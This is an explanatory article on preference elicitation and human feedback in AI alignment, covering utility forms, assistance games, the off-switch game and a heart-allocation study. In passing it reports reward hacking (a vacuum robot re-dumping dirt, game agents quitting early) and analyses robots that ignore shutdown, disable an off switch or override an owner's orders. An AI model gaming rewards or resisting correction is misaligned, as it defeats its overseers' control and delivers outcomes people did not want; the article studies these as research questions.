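# Preference elicitation for AI systems and the use of human feedback in alignment

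## What preference elicitation is and why AI systems need it

Preference elicitation means asking people questions, watching their choices or collecting their feedback to learn what they want in enough detail that someone else can act on it. Decision analysts developed its methods to help people make hard choices, such as where a government should build an airport. Computer scientists later adapted them for product recommenders, robots that work around people, and chatbots. In these systems, the elicited preferences replace an objective that a programmer would otherwise write by hand.

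### The basic terms, and a robot with a mug of coffee

Suppose a robot carries coffee across an office to its owner and can take any of three routes. Route A is 2 m long, and the robot spends 3 s close to an open laptop. Route B is 3 m long, and the robot spends 1 s close to the laptop. Route C is 5 m long and never comes near it.

The routes are the *alternatives*, the things under comparison, and a *preference* is the owner's ranking of one above another. The full record of a delivery, with the robot's position and movement at every moment, is a *trajectory*: the sequence of states and actions that makes up one stretch of behaviour. Path length and seconds near the laptop are *features*, measurable properties of an alternative. A *utility function* gives each alternative a number so that preferred alternatives get higher numbers; when it scores behaviour step by step, researchers call it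 a reward function. For this owner,

utility = −(length + θ × seconds near the laptop),

where θ is the number of extra metres she would accept to spare the laptop one second of exposure. The robot has the formula but lacks θ. Before any questions, it treats the values 0.25, 1 and 3 as equally likely.

| Route | Length | Time near laptop | Utility if θ = 0.25 | Utility if θ = 1 | Utility if θ = 3 |
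|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | 3 s | **−2.75** | −5 | −11 |
| B | 3 m | 1 s | −3.25 | **−4** | −6 |
| C | 5 m | 0 s | −5 | −5 | **−5** |

So the best route is A for an owner with θ = 0.25, B for one with θ = 1 and C for one with θ = 3. A *query* is a question that helps tell these owners apart, often "which of these two do you prefer?" Route A beats route B only when θ is below 0.5, so an owner who reliably picks A over B must have θ = 0.25. An owner who picks B could have θ = 1 or θ = 3.

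*Regret* is the utility lost by acting on an estimate instead of the person's true preferences. If the robot has to choose without asking, the average utilities are −6.25 for A, −4.42 for B and −5 for C, so it chooses B. The owner's regret is then 0.5 if θ is 0.25, 0 if θ is 1, and 1 if θ is 3, which averages 0.5. Asking questions before a single delivery can therefore save her at most 0.5 on average, equivalent to half a metre. If the questions bother her more than that, asking makes her worse off.

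### Why designers ask

A programmer could instead have told the robot to take the shortest route. The robot would then always take A, leaving the owner with θ = 3 6 units worse off than with C. Counting length is reasonable, but the instruction leaves out the laptop. A programmer who remembers to include the laptop may still forget something else, such as the cat.

Omissions of this kind do more damage when a system searches hard for a high score. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects further examples from simulations and games, including agents that leave a game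 early to avoid negative rewards or gather intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. The survey also asks what a suitable reward function would even be for a household robot or a car in city traffic.

Even with a complete list of features, people would still differ. In the coffee example, everyone could agree on what matters and still disagree about θ. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a subtler case. Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and to the same degree. Both think the chance of getting a table there is about 50%, while the mediocre one is certain to have room. Nate chooses to try the fashionable restaurant, and Kate chooses the mediocre one. An assistant that knew the odds and how they valued the restaurants, but not their attitudes to risk, would book the wrong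 dinner for one of them.

### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a robot learn what its owner wants by watching her. It infers a reward function from her behaviour, assuming that she is doing the task well and ignoring the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in this method for building useful machines. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function as its own would try to drink coffee itself instead of making it for her. Second, an owner who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it poorly, because she never shows it where the spare beans are.

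Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now more often called an assistance game, has two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the person's reward. The person knows the parameters of that reward, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over them. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The robot isn't programmed to ask, nor the person to teach, but doing so can help both players because what the robot learns about the reward can help it increase the reward they share.

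In a small example from the same paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she worked as if alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that initially considered every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for a paperclip would conclude that her value is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that interprets her choice as a deliberate signal of her preferences makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

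Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot can fail if it does not treat its partner's moves as signals. The robot helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, the only good move towards the first shape is to put a block on the side, while the second shape allows a block on the side or on top. If the robot models its partner as working alone, seeing a block go on the side only doubles its odds on the first shape. If it started with a probability below one third on that shape, it still favours the second, and a partner who wants the first has no move that will stop it from building the wrong one. A robot that expects its partner to signal treats the same move as decisive evidence for the first shape.

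Ideal play in an assistance game is hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to planning for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, which is easier than the general two-player problem but still hard. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac obtain exact solutions only for a restricted class of games in which one human action can settle the goal. The assistance game is therefore mostly useful as a description of what a helpful system should do, which designers can use to judge methods that need less computation.

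### The off-switch argument and its conditions

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known result from this line of work, which concerns correction. In the game, a robot is considering one action. It can act at once without consulting the person, announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0.

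The coffee robot fits this game if only route A is open and a delivered coffee is worth 7 to the owner. Delivery by A is then worth 5 − 3θ to her, which is 4.25, 2 or −4 depending on θ. If the robot goes ahead, the average value is 0.75. If it waits, an owner who knows her own preferences stops it only in the third case, which raises the average by 1.33 to (4.25 + 2 + 0)/3, or 2.08.

In general, if U is the value of the action to the person, a person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once (the average of U) or switching off (0). It is strictly better than both whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if the robot is nearly sure it is right, though the gain shrinks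 as its confidence grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the standard theorem that free, accurate information cannot make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

The proof depends on several conditions, one of which is that the person is a good enough judge. If the coffee owner gave the wrong answer a fixed fraction of the time, the robot would do better not to wait for her once that fraction passed 39%. If the robot were certain of θ, any error on her part would be a reason to go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove for a repeated game that a robot must sometimes disobey an imperfect person to do the best for her.

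That conclusion depends on how accurate the robot's model of her is. If a coffee robot's formula contains only route length, no version of its model makes route C the best choice, so when the owner orders C, the robot attributes the order to human error and takes A. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked some of the features a person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than the blindly obedient robot. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a simpler mistake, a sign error in the reward function with a 10% chance of occurring. In half of those cases, the faulty system ignores the shutdown command and causes a loss of 50. This alone reduces the expected result by 2.5, more than the 2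 that the best possible run could achieve. Hard-wiring obedience to the shutdown command raises the expected result to 0.9, provided the system cannot bypass the button.

The person also needs to know what the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) imagines an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, only the assistant knows which of the two the code fits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Working code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. The wrong code crashes the old system (−5) and fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old, for an average of 1. If it runs old-style code without asking and waits only when it has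 new-style code, the average is 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can do better with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her. The paper also proves that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it is again optimal to leave the decision to the user. For elicitation, this means a question should include the facts a person needs to answer it. A related proof in *Human Control* (2023) likewise requires that the system know what the person has observed, and that she never request a shutdown without need.

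Finally, the result assumes that there is only one round and that asking the person does her no harm. If an interruption made the coffee owner worse off by more than 1.33, the robot would act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot that could learn about her wishes elsewhere might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide. Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because a robot with very vague estimates chooses badly.

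The argument is weak as a safety guarantee because it fails under the programming errors that an off switch is meant to catch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses this by making deference a separate objective that takes priority over the task, so that deference no longer has to emerge from uncertainty. The argument is much stronger as a reason for a helpful system to ask questions. Its conditions imply that a question is worth asking when the answer could change the system's action, the person is likely to know the answer, and the interruption causes little disruption.

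### Whose preferences, and which ones

The coffee robot only has to fit the preferences of its one owner. Much of the current work on language models instead involves training one system on the judgements of many people and then releasing it to others who were never asked for theirs. This is usual in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score well on a model of human judgements.

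The arithmetic of the two jobs can look the same. Suppose a third of all owners have each value of θ, and a manufacturer must ship every robot with the same route. Route B is again the best compromise, with an average regret of 0.5. The single owner's robot can remove that regret by asking her what she prefers. The manufacturer can't remove it even by questioning every customer, because it now comes from disagreement among owners, with the careful ones bearing most of it.

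Even for one person, "what she wants" has more than one meaning. *Stated preferences* are what people say they want. *Revealed preferences* are what their choices or ratings imply, an idea economists trace to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. *Considered preferences* are what people would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. The owner might tell the robot to be quick, which suggests a θ of 0.25, but take route B when she carries her own mug. After she sees a spilled latte break a colleague's laptop and hears what the repair cost, she might want route C.

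The assistance game avoids this difficulty by assuming that the person knows her reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that users are usually not very aware of all their preferences, and may convey them more easily through choices than through description. But choices can also mislead, because people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. The way the owner walks past the laptop may therefore be a poor guide to how she wants a robot to move. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply records approval at one moment, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac warn that such signals tend to leave out later consequences. Considered preferences leave no direct record, so a system can only extrapolate to them, and somebody has to decide which facts and how much reflection should count.

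### A short history

The modern theory starts with the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s, they showed that if a person's choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms, she chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function. This suggested a way to measure the function. If the worst route is assigned 0 and the best 1, the owner can be offered a choice between the middle route for certain and a gamble between the other two. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives a 70% chance of the best route, the middle route has utility 0.7.

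Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned this into a working method for decisions with several conflicting goals in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An analyst interviewed the decision-maker about each goal and then about the trade-offs between them. These interviews were long, and around 2000 computer scientists began to study how few questions would be enough. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr treated the unknown utility function as a random quantity, with starting probabilities based on people already interviewed, and chose the question they expected to improve the final decision most. They tested this on prenatal diagnosis. Craig Boutilier treated the interview as a planning problem in which each question takes effort and each answer may be wrong. The coffee robot, with its three possible values of θ, belongs to this tradition.

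A second line of work came from robotics and game-playing. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, replacing numerical rewards with judgements such as "this behaviour is better than that one". Paul Christiano and co-authors scaled the idea up in 2017. People watched pairs of clips, a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their picks, and the agent trained to score well on those predictions. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task whose reward is awkward to write by hand. Because no analyst had listed the features of a good backflip, the method was far more flexible than an interview about trade-offs, but its results were much harder to inspect.

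### The steps of an elicitation

Preference elicitation follows roughly the same steps in every application. The designer first chooses a form for the preferences, as the coffee example did by assuming that length and exposure add up. The designer then chooses what to ask people for: comparisons, ratings, corrections, demonstrations or plain descriptions. Answers are never perfectly reliable, so the designer also needs a *response model*, an assumption about how likely a person is to give each answer given her preferences. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a choice between two alternatives becomes more predictable as the gap in their utilities grows. The system uses the response model to turn answers into a *posterior*, the probability of each possible utility function given the answers so far. It uses the posterior to pick the next query or to decide that another answer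 would not be worth the trouble, at which point it stops asking and acts.

The last step is to test the estimate on data that wasn't used to make it. The coffee robot could offer its owner a fourth route and see whether she ranks it where the formula does. If she doesn't, more questions about θ may not help, and the designer has to go back to the first step and ask what the formula leaves out.

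## Choosing a form for the preferences

People can answer only a few questions, usually far fewer than there are alternatives. Assuming a form for the preferences lets a system use one answer to infer preferences between alternatives it didn't ask about. When the coffee robot's owner picks route B over route A, the robot can infer from the formula −(length + θ × seconds near the laptop) that θ > 0.5. She would therefore also take a 12 m route with 2 s near the laptop over a 10 m route with 7 s. Without a formula, the robot would learn that she prefers B to A, but nothing about route C or the office upstairs.

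Designers often start from a weak assumption called monotonicity, which says that improving an outcome on one objective, with the others unchanged, never makes it worse. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove that this assumption is too weak on its own. With 20 objectives, there are 184,756 outcomes that have the same positive score on ten objectives and zero on the other ten. None is at least as good as another on every objective, so monotonicity does not rank them. If two people each accept some of these outcomes and reject the rest, with no pattern to their choices, the best result for the pair is an outcome that both accept, if there is one. Finding it means searching two private lists for a common entry.

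Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s that, in the worst case, this search takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries. That number grows exponentially with the number of objectives, from 20 for six objectives to about 138 billion for 40. A comparison with three possible answers (the first, the second, no difference) conveys less than 1.6 bits, so the number of questions grows exponentially too. The proof applies to finding the exact best outcome for people whose tastes have no pattern. Real tastes are more regular, and a good outcome may be much easier to find than the best one. But a designer who wants a guarantee has to specify how tastes are regular.

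### Six weights for allocating hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues assume that utility is linear, meaning that an outcome's utility is the sum of its scores on each objective, multiplied by fixed weights. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so with six objectives there are five ratios between weights to learn. Under this assumption, the minimum number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives.

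Zilberstein and colleagues apply their approach to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States, where lung patients are already ranked by a weighted score and officials are considering one for hearts. To set such weights, existing exercises ask people which patient attributes should count for more. The researchers think this confuses means with ends, so they asked people to compare the results of two whole allocation systems instead. In one sample question, the second system gained more life years per donor (10.4 against 9.7) and kept more people alive on the waiting list for a year (67.4% against 53.5%), but gave transplants to fewer socio-economically disadvantaged patients (57.2% against 62.6%).

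Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the study, making an average of 40 comparisons each. Life years gained received an average weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28. The other four objectives (the overall transplant rate, the transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel) shared the remaining 0.35. Each participant then answered ten more questions, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of those answers. Some of the wrong predictions may be due to participants' mistakes, and others to preferences that do not follow a weighted sum.

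To look for such departures, the researchers gave language models the answers of the 13 participants who had also explained their choices in writing. The best language model predicted 79.2% of these participants' further answers and the linear utility predicted 82.3%, a difference of four answers out of 130. This is decent evidence that the explanations added little to what the weights captured, though the test could not detect a small departure.

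The researchers then averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to score well on them. In a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility available to a planner with perfect foresight, against 66% for the current US policy. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain reached 92%, so most of the gain did not depend on the finer weights. The elicited weights mattered more for who received the hearts. The trained policy transplanted 66.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, compared with 60.8% under the simple rule. The utility percentages are calculated from the participants' own averaged weights, so they cannot show whether these 26 academics weighed the objectives as patients or surgeons would.

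### Rankings and expected utility

The least demanding of the standard forms is a complete, transitive ranking. Completeness means that, for any two alternatives, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Three routes have six possible rankings without ties, and three comparisons are always enough to find hers. Ten routes have about 3.6 million, and finding hers can take 22 or more comparisons. A utility function for such a ranking represents only the order, so the values 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 are equivalent. The ranking doesn't cover new routes, so the robot can't use it to judge one. This form also can't represent people who can't compare two options or who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which the next section discusses.

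Expected utility extends the ranking to gambles. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, list the four axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and note that, conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles as well as certain outcomes. Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B for certain. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both doesn't change that preference.

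The theorem reduces preferences over infinitely many gambles to one utility per outcome. Setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 leaves *n* − 2 utilities to elicit for *n* outcomes, or just one for three routes.

These utilities also reflect the person's attitude to risk. Someone who would rather have $50,000 than an even chance of $100,000 gets more utility from the first $50,000 than from the second, so her utility curve for money flattens as it rises (it is concave). Kate chose the safe restaurant although she liked the fashionable one more than twice as much. Expected utility can describe her choice only by giving the fashionable restaurant less than twice the utility of the safe one. These utilities predict which restaurant she books, but because they also reflect her attitude to risk, they don't measure how much she likes each one.

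The independence axiom has the most famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. When people can have $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many take the certain million. When the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the chance of $5 million. Within each pair, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical, so no utility function for money produces both choices.

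### How much the shape of the curve helps

Money can take any value, so its utility is a curve, and a finite number of answers can't determine that curve without further assumptions. Two such assumptions are monotonicity, which means the curve rises with the amount, and concavity, which means it rises less steeply as the amount grows. If the curve runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100,000, concavity alone implies that the utility of $50,000 is at least 0.5, before the person has answered any questions.

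Chen and Liu tested the value of such assumptions on a simulated person with a known, concave curve, who would swap an even chance of $100,000 for about $11,500 in cash. They estimated the curve at 50 points, using 400 to 5,000 of this person's choices between random gambles. They compared four sets of assumptions about the curve's shape: monotonicity, concavity and a limit on steepness; monotonicity and concavity; monotonicity alone; and none. All four estimates approached the true curve as the number of choices grew, and those with more assumptions approached it faster. The limit on steepness made little difference because it was set very loosely. Chen and Liu plot the errors but don't give a single figure for the speed-up.

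The direction of that result is more informative than the number of questions. The simulated person was monotone and risk-averse by construction, so every assumption was true. Her answers were also close to random, because Chen and Liu added response errors of scale 10 to utilities between 0 and 1. She would choose $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. They cite evidence that real people who face the same risky choice again give the same answer about 75–85% of the time. A real interview should therefore need far fewer answers, and the shape assumptions may then matter less.

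In their theory, with *N* points on the curve and *K* answers, the error bound shrinks like 1/*N* + √(*N*/*K*), so the number of answers has to grow faster than the number of points.

More answers can't correct a false assumption about the shape of a utility curve. Suppose someone's true utility for $50,000 is 0.3, on a scale where nothing is 0 and $100,000 is 1. She would rather have an even chance of $100,000, since that gamble is worth 0.5 to her, but a concave estimate never puts $50,000 below 0.5 and so never ranks the gamble higher. Concavity is a doubtful assumption when losses are possible, because people may take risks to avoid a loss that they wouldn't take to make a gain, which gives an S-shaped curve. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) tries to recover such curves from ten questions. When the analyst knows nothing in advance about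 a curve's shape or steepness, the more efficient method in that paper is to choose questions that cut the set of remaining candidates near its centre.

### Adding up separate features

Most outcomes have several features, and the number of utilities multiplies with them. Six features with five levels each make 15,625 outcomes, so an analyst who assumes only expected utility has 15,623 numbers to find. An *additive* utility gives each feature its own curve and sums them:

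u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u₆(x₆).

That leaves 23 numbers: four for each feature once its worst level counts as 0, less one for the choice of unit.

For gambles, this saving depends on a condition that people's preferences can easily violate. Suppose one coin flip decides between a short route that avoids the laptop and a long route that passes it. A second flip decides between a short route that passes the laptop and a long route that avoids it. Each length and each level of exposure has a 50% chance in both flips, so an additive utility function gives them the same average utility. But an owner who dreads a long route that also passes the laptop will prefer the second flip.

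Additive utility also fails when outcomes are certain if features interact. Time near the laptop is dangerous when the mug is open and almost harmless when it has a lid, and adding separate curves for lid and exposure can't express that. *Generalised additive* utility gives each group of interacting features its own table and sums over the groups. Groups may overlap, for example if exposure also interacts with how full the mug is. If two of the six features interact, the count rises from 23 to 39. However, the designer has to know which features belong together, and if all six belong in one group, the count returns to 15,623.

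*Linear* utility is additive utility in which every feature's curve is a straight line. Each feature then needs only a weight, so *d* features leave *d* − 1 independent ratios between weights to learn. The coffee robot has two features, so it needs only one number, θ.

A form this strong rules out many preferences. The coffee formula can produce only four of the six possible rankings of routes A, B and C. It can never put B last, because B loses to A only if θ is below 0.5 and loses to C only if θ is above 2. If an owner does put B last, the designer learns that the formula leaves something out, perhaps a dog that sleeps along route B.

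The formula also rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose that building work closes route B, and the robot can instead take route D, which is 4 m long and passes near the laptop for 1.5 s. D beats A only if θ is above 1.33 and beats C only if θ is below 0.67, so no value of θ makes it the best of the three open routes. Yet D is the obvious choice for an owner who thinks that the coffee goes cold after 4 m and that a second or two near the laptop is fine but three is reckless. An additive utility would fit her preferences, as would a linear one with extra features, such as the square of the exposure, though each extra feature needs another weight.

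### Strict priorities and conditional preferences

Some people don't trade one feature off against another. A *lexicographic* order, named after the way a dictionary sorts words, compares alternatives on the most important feature and uses the next one only to break a tie. An owner who puts laptop safety first compares routes by seconds of exposure and then by length, and so chooses route C. Only the order of the features has to be elicited, not weights. Six features can be ordered in 720 ways, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right one.

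For the three routes, any θ above 2 gives the same choice as this owner's rule. In another office, avoiding one second of exposure might take a detour of 10 m, which requires a θ above 10, or 100 m, which requires a θ above 100. For any fixed θ, a long enough detour will make the robot pass the laptop against her wishes. But if no detour in the building exceeds 50 m and the robot measures exposure in whole seconds, any θ above 50 works, so a linear form can give the same choices as a strict priority over a limited range.

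The same owner violates the continuity axiom. Suppose she must choose between a long route that certainly avoids the laptop and a gamble that will probably yield a short route that avoids it but might yield one that passes it. If safety always comes first, she refuses the gamble, however small the chance of passing the laptop. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) start from Melvin Hausner's older theorem that, without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. They identify a simple condition under which a single reward number cannot represent someone's preferences and a pair of numbers is necessary.

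*Hierarchical* orders relax the rule by letting several features share a level. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, illustrate this with the Moral Machine, an experiment that asks people which of two groups to save in a car accident. Suppose someone saves one adult and four children over two adults, three children and three dogs. She may be putting children first and adults second, or she may be counting people first, finding five in each group, and then counting children. To tell the two apart, one could ask her to choose between three children and a group of two adults and two children.

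Strict priorities work poorly when ties are rare. If the robot measures exposure to the millisecond, two routes almost never tie, so the owner's second priority almost never affects the choice. The robot would walk an extra 500 m to spare the laptop a tenth of a second of exposure. A threshold often fixes this. If the owner counts any exposure up to 1 s as safe, B and C tie on safety and the robot takes B, which is shorter.

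A conditional preference network, or *CP-net*, records preferences that depend on circumstances. It combines a diagram showing which features affect the person's preferences about others with a table of statements that hold when everything else is equal. The owner might say she prefers a lid on the mug, the short route past the laptop if there is a lid, and the detour if there isn't. These three statements rank all four combinations, from a lid and the short route at the top to no lid and the short route at the bottom. For ten features with two options each, where each feature depends on at most two others, at most 40 statements are needed to cover 1,024 outcomes.

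CP-nets suit the way people talk, since nobody has to give a number. But they don't represent how strong a preference is. If the owner prefers hot coffee to lukewarm and a quiet robot to a noisy one, the net doesn't show whether she would accept some noise to get her coffee hot. Working out whether a large net ranks one outcome above another can also take a long chain of reasoning. George and Ozaki call CP-nets perhaps the most convincing of the earlier models of preference, but also less tractable.

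### Gaussian-process utilities

A designer who doesn't know the shape of the utility function can assume only that similar alternatives have similar utilities. A *Gaussian process* expresses this assumption by treating the unknown utilities as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. The designer supplies a rule, called the kernel, for how strongly any two of them correlate. With a common kernel and a length scale of 2 m, the correlation is 0.88 between the utilities of two routes that differ by 1 m in length, and 0.01 if they differ by 6 m. Praise for route B therefore raises the estimate for a slightly longer version of it but barely changes the estimate for a route three times as long.

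The form has no fixed list of quantities to elicit, and it can follow curves, compromises and interactions that a linear utility would miss, but questions have to cover the whole range of alternatives. A grid with five levels per feature has five points for one feature and 15,625 for six. The form also does badly at sharp thresholds. If touching the laptop is a disaster and missing it by a centimetre is harmless, assuming smoothness wrongly lowers the estimated utility of nearby safe routes. Zilberstein and colleagues explain that they chose another approach because Bayesian methods of this kind depend on the starting distribution and the response model, can need heavy computation, and generally estimate uncertainty without giving a worst-case guarantee.

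### Behaviour over time

A robot's behaviour is a long sequence of steps, and scoring each sequence as a separate alternative is hopeless. With three possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. Reinforcement learning therefore usually assumes that utility adds up over time. As *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) defines it, the return of a trajectory is

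r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, a restriction known as the Markov property. If the robot's world has ten states, 30 rewards (one for each state and action) can then rank all 3.5 billion sequences.

The discount factor, γ, is part of the preference. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward function and γ as a pair that together rank trajectories. Suppose two routes have the same length, but one passes the laptop for 1 s at the start and the other for 2 s after ten seconds. With no discounting, the first is better because it spends less time passing the laptop. If γ is 0.9 per second, the later 2 s count as 0.66 s, so the second is better. An engineer who chooses γ to make training stable therefore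 also changes how the robot ranks routes.

Rewards that are added up step by step also can't represent preferences about how the steps fit together. For example, the robot might pass two junctions where it can keep to the left or the right of the corridor. The owner doesn't mind which side it takes, as long as it takes the same side at both, so that her colleagues can predict where it will go. Preferring left–left to left–right requires a higher reward for left at the second junction, but preferring right–right to right–left requires a higher reward for right there, so no reward function can represent both preferences. A designer could reward only left and get acceptable behaviour, but a system that learned rewards from the owner's comparisons might well infer that she was indifferent at both junctions.

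David Abel and co-authors proved the general point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered three kinds of specification (a set of acceptable policies, or rules for choosing actions; a ranking of policies; and a ranking of trajectories) and showed that each kind includes some that no Markov reward function can express. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Michael Bowling and co-authors later proved that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth requires that putting the same first step in front of two futures shrinks the difference in value between them by the factor γ and changes nothing else. The corridor owner's preferences violate this axiom because a first step to the left reverses her preference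 about the second step.

One remedy is to include history in the state. If the state records which side the robot took at the first junction, the second junction becomes two states with separate rewards, and the contradiction disappears. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of the history to record, and the number of rewards grows with each part added.

Another option is to state preferences directly over goals that unfold in time. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) writes the goals as logical formulas about sequences of events and compiles a ranking of them into a preference automaton, a machine that tracks which events have happened and whose states are ranked. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives an example that tracks whether one event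 occurs before another. For the coffee robot, that could be putting down the full mug before picking up the empty one. The automaton can leave some goals unranked. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses how to learn such preferences from comparisons.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) drops the assumption altogether and gives each whole trajectory a single value that need not break down into steps. This form can represent the corridor owner's preferences, but each of the 3.5 billion sequences again needs its own value unless the designer assumes some other structure.

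### Comparing the forms

The heart study gives a sense of how many questions people will answer. Its forty comparisons conveyed at most about 63 bits, which was enough to estimate five ratios with useful accuracy but would be far too little for thousands of separate utilities. A designer limited to that many questions has to accept a strong form, and it makes sense to use a few of them to test cases where the form could be wrong, such as a choice between routes A, C and D.

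| Form | What it assumes | What there is to elicit | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | Any two alternatives are comparable, with no cycles | The order of *n* alternatives | Short, fixed lists |
| Expected utility | The four axioms for gambles | *n* − 2 utilities, or a curve | Medical and financial decisions under risk |
| Additive | Features contribute separately | One curve per feature | Decisions with several objectives |
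| Generalised additive | Only features in the same group interact | One table per group | Products whose options affect one another |
| Linear | Every extra unit of a feature counts the same | *d* − 1 ratios of weights | Organ allocation in Zilberstein and colleagues; robots with hand-picked features |
| Lexicographic or hierarchical | A lower priority only breaks ties | The order of the features or groups | Rules such as safety before speed |
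| CP-net | Preferences hold with everything else equal | One statement per feature and condition | Choosing options for a product or plan |
| Gaussian process | Similar alternatives have similar utilities | No fixed number; answers across the whole range | A few measurable features and an unknown shape |
| Additive reward over time | Each step's value depends only on the current state, action and next state | One reward per state and action, or weights on features | Reinforcement learning |
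| Preference automaton | A short memory of events captures what matters | A ranking of temporal goals | Tasks where order matters |

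## Preferences that do not fit a single ranking

Most of the forms above assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive, and that their choice between two options doesn't depend on which others are available. People violate each of these assumptions. A method that accepts only "A" or "B" hides these violations because every question still gets an answer, and they appear in the data as noise, a tie, or a preference the person doesn't have.

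### Indifference and incomparability

Suppose the coffee robot's owner says she has no preference between route A (2 m, 3 s near the laptop) and route B (3 m, 1 s). She may be indifferent, meaning that the two are equally good to her. Or she may find them incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. The standard example in philosophy is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that perfect knowledge of the consequences would not have made his choice any easier. A minority of philosophers think instead that such choices are hard only because we don't know enough.

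The small-improvement test distinguishes the two cases by improving A slightly and asking her again. If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, so she should now choose the improved A. If she still has no preference, A and B were not equal.

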